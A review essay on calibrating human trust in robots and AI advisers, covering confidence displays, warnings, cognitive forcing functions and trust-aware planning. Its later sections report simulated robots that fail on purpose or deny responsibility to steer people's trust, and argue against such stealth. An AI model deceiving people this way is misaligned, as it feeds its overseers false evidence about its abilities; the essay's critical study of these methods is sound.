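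A single model of trust may also fit some people badly. Guo and Yang (2020) identified three patterns in how people's trust changes, which they call the Bayesian decision maker, the oscillator and the disbeliever. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) used data from 340 people to model reliance as a function of trust and self-confidence, both of which matter in a disagreement.

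Asking people how much they trust the robot may still work better than inferring their trust from their behavior. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried several ways to detect high and low trust from people's interactions with an AI assistant. None was accurate enough, so they used trust ratings that participants gave after every question. A household robot that asked for a rating after every piece of advice would soon annoy people.

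### Comparing trust with reliability on one decision

Okamura and Yamada infer trust from people's choices instead of measuring it as a number. If a person chooses the robot's inspection over their own, the researchers infer that the person thinks the robot is better at the task. The system then only has to check whether the robot is better. Designers could calculate the robot's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and estimate the person's accuracy from conditions or practice trials.

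The accuracy figures for the person and the robot must both apply to the decision at hand, and a robot may not detect when it is less accurate than usual. Srinivasan and Thomason included an overconfident assistant that answered 64% of science questions correctly but displayed an average confidence of over 70%. Their participants were right 67% of the time without help. A participant of average accuracy who compared that 67% with the displayed confidence would follow an adviser less accurate than they were.

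### Stating confidence and giving warnings

A robot can state how likely each of its answers is to be right, which gives people a reason to follow some and reject others. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people's reliance on an AI matched its accuracy significantly better when they were shown how certain it was, or when it asked them questions. Written explanations had no significant effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) notes that the way uncertainty is displayed also matters, and cites earlier work in which ordered levels worked better than other formats.

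People may ignore a reliability figure that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada's pothole simulator constantly displayed the reliability of the automatic inspection, which fell from 90% to 50% when a thunderstorm began. People who saw only this display inspected 15% of the images themselves before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that was not statistically significant. During the storm, they should have inspected nearly all the images themselves, since people who did so were right almost 90% of the time.

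Other participants also received a warning if they chose the automatic inspection when their own would have been better, and had made the same mistake at either of the previous two checkpoints. The warning took one of four forms, including the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." The table shows the results for the 116 people who inspected enough checkpoints.

| Warning | Own inspections before the storm | Own inspections during the storm | Accuracy during the storm |
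|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People in all four warning groups inspected significantly more images themselves once the storm began. During the storm, only the group with the written message inspected significantly more than the group without warnings. The message only repeated information about the drone that was already on the display, so its advantage probably came from its timing and its reference to people's choice.

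The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, although the group with the written message was significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. The researchers expected a manual inspection to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10, so the extra inspections that the warnings prompted in that group would have added about two seconds per checkpoint. They knew when the drone was unreliable because they had arranged the storm, but a robot that underestimated its own reliability would warn people away from good advice.

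Okamura and Yamada did not test warnings against undertrust, but Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct both undertrust and overtrust. They asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients from descriptions of symptoms. Participants gave an answer, saw the assistant's advice and confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and rated their trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

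The assistant then adapted to these ratings by giving reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, perhaps because people who already distrust the assistant need a reason to reconsider more than they need time. The explanations also worked with a real language model. But people told the assistant how much they trusted it and learned the correct answer after every question, and a robot will often lack these advantages.

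### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt the habit of accepting advice without thinking. Doctors have long used similar techniques, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. One version made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to request it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

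| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Identified the right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly helped when the advice was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Across all questions, the designs made almost no difference. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people identified the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing design. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people miss some good advice.

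The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may be no better than asking people for their own answer first. Adding a confidence figure to the immediate advice made no significant difference. People found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs that reduced over-reliance most tended to receive the worst ratings. Forcing designs may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. For other people the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

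Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance and reduce trust. Even requiring people to answer first has a limited effect. All the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment did so, but those with high trust still accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses.

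*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports from an analysis of more than 100 studies that many people would rather avoid the effort of checking advice, so designers can help by making it easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. By this standard, a photograph with each tablet marked would be more useful to the robot's owner than a paragraph about how the robot's camera works.

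### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can take a person's trust into account when choosing its actions, even before they disagree. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that does this while clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can take over or let it continue.

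The arm uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can't observe the person's trust directly, so it estimates it from its own performance and from whether the person intervenes. It compares sequences of actions by the total reward it expects, including any effect on trust. If the person let the robot move the glass, the team earned three points if it succeeded and lost nine if it failed. If the person took over, the team earned nothing. A person should therefore let the robot try only if they think it has more than a 75% chance of success. The team lost no points if the robot failed to move a bottle, so even a distrustful person could let it try.

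The robot learned to move the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and began with the glass, testing them with 201 people online and 20 in person. Both robots always moved the objects successfully. When the robot had started with the bottles, people took over the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person, and the teams earned significantly more points.

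Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots, although people intervened less with one of them. Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to a primacy effect, because a success raised trust more when it came earlier. However, ordinary learning would produce the same pattern. They also cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures reduced trust much more than later ones.

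In simulations, Chen and colleagues then gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and let it fail on purpose with other objects. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If they did not, it inferred that their trust was high, failed with the bottles on purpose and left the glass until last, when the person was more likely to stop it. In this version, the team lost 0.9 points if the robot failed with all three bottles and an average of 7.8 if it tried the glass. Failing on purpose was therefore worthwhile if it made the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. A robot that planned only to maximise trust scored significantly lower, averaging −1.65 compared with −1.36.

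These simulations had no human participants, so they do not show how people would react to deliberate failures. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) applies a related idea to a robot car that shapes a driver's beliefs over repeated merges. It compares three versions of the car in a study where people use a steering wheel and answer questions about trust, comfort and predictability.

### One disagreement with twenty seconds left

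Suppose a person and a robot are solving a picture puzzle with two possible answers, and 20 seconds remain. The person has chosen A and the robot says B. The person is right on 70% of such puzzles. The robot has been right 80% of the time overall but is right on only 55% of blurred pictures, and this picture is blurred. Using the 80% figure in the disagreement formula, the person thinks the robot has a 63% chance of being right this time, so they will switch to B unless something changes their mind. The 55% figure gives the true chance, which is 34%.

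The person could also make the opposite mistake and trust the robot too little. If they had seen it make an early error and expected it to be right only half the time, they would keep A, even though the robot was right on 90% of pictures like this one and B had a 79% chance of being correct. The table shows what each measure could do in the two cases.

| Measure | The person trusts the robot too much | The person trusts the robot too little |
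|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence | "55%" is a reason to keep A | "90%" is a reason to switch to B |
| Warning about over-reliance | Prompts a second look, if the person has made the same mistake recently | Does nothing |
| Answering first | Reveals the disagreement, but not who is right | May make A harder to give up |
| Waiting 30 seconds | Takes longer than the time left | Takes longer than the time left |
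| Giving reasons | The robot points out the blur | The robot points out the detail that supports B |
| Planning around trust | Had to happen in earlier rounds | Had to happen in earlier rounds |

Stating the robot's confidence is the quickest measure that helps in both cases, provided the figure is accurate. The pothole experiment suggests that people could overlook the figure if it appeared with every answer. The robot might therefore state its confidence only when it differs sharply from its usual record, for example by saying that the picture is blurred and that it gets about half of such pictures wrong. This message would combine a confidence figure, a reason and a well-timed warning, but an experiment would need to test whether people could use it in 20 seconds.

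### Whether a robot may influence trust by stealth

The simulated robot that drops bottles on purpose deceives people for their own benefit. The deception makes their trust in its handling of the glass more accurate and reduces the team's expected losses. Chen and colleagues describe this as matching trust to the robot's abilities.

But the deception makes people's trust in the robot less accurate, because it gives them false evidence that the robot can't pick up bottles. The method also depends on secrecy, because Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them. If people knew that robots staged failures, they could no longer treat a failure as good evidence of what a robot can do.

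Raising trust can mislead people too. Moving the bottles first was harmless in the experiments because the robot was equally good with the glass. If it had been bad with glasses, its successes with bottles would have made people less likely to stop it when they should have. A robot can also influence people without trying to change their opinion of it. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot unbalanced a pendulum so that the person helping to control it would become more involved.

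Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) found that, under one model of how trust affects behaviour, a robot planning for the best results would deliberately manipulate a person's trust. They corrected this by rewarding the robot for establishing trust, with little loss in team performance. But a robot programmed to seek trust can gain trust it doesn't deserve. With the probabilities from the delivery experiment, a robot designed to keep trust as high as possible after a failure would deny responsibility whenever it estimated the chance of high trust at above about 42%, even if the failure was its own fault. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against deceptive denials but see no ethical problem with truthful ones.

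A better rule would let robots influence trust only by methods that still work when people know about them, such as confidence figures, warnings and true explanations. This would rule out deliberate failures, which are unnecessary if a robot can say that it often drops glasses. Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure partly because their robot arm could not speak.

A staged failure might save a person in danger who has no time to take in an honest warning, but only if the robot has correctly judged both the person's trust and its own reliability. Xu and Howard's predictions were least accurate after an error. An open warning gives the person a chance to correct the robot if it has misjudged either one, which a secretly staged failure does not.

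Responsibility is harder to settle, because the person who makes the final decision may not be able to make it well. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, give the example of Tesla, which tells drivers to stay attentive while its autopilot controls the car, even though people's minds naturally wander. They recommend robots that detect when people are distracted and warn them about situations the robot may not be able to handle. They also suggest avoiding features that encourage people to think of a robot as human.

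If the robot in the puzzle clearly states that it is right on only 55% of blurred pictures, and the person has time to consider this but still chooses B, the mistake is largely the person's. If the robot's designers hid the figure or staged its earlier successes and failures, they controlled the evidence and should share responsibility for the choice. They should also share responsibility if a staged failure leads the person to reject good advice. Whoever set the time limit may also be partly responsible, because a person with 20 seconds and no way to check the answer can do little more than decide whom to believe.
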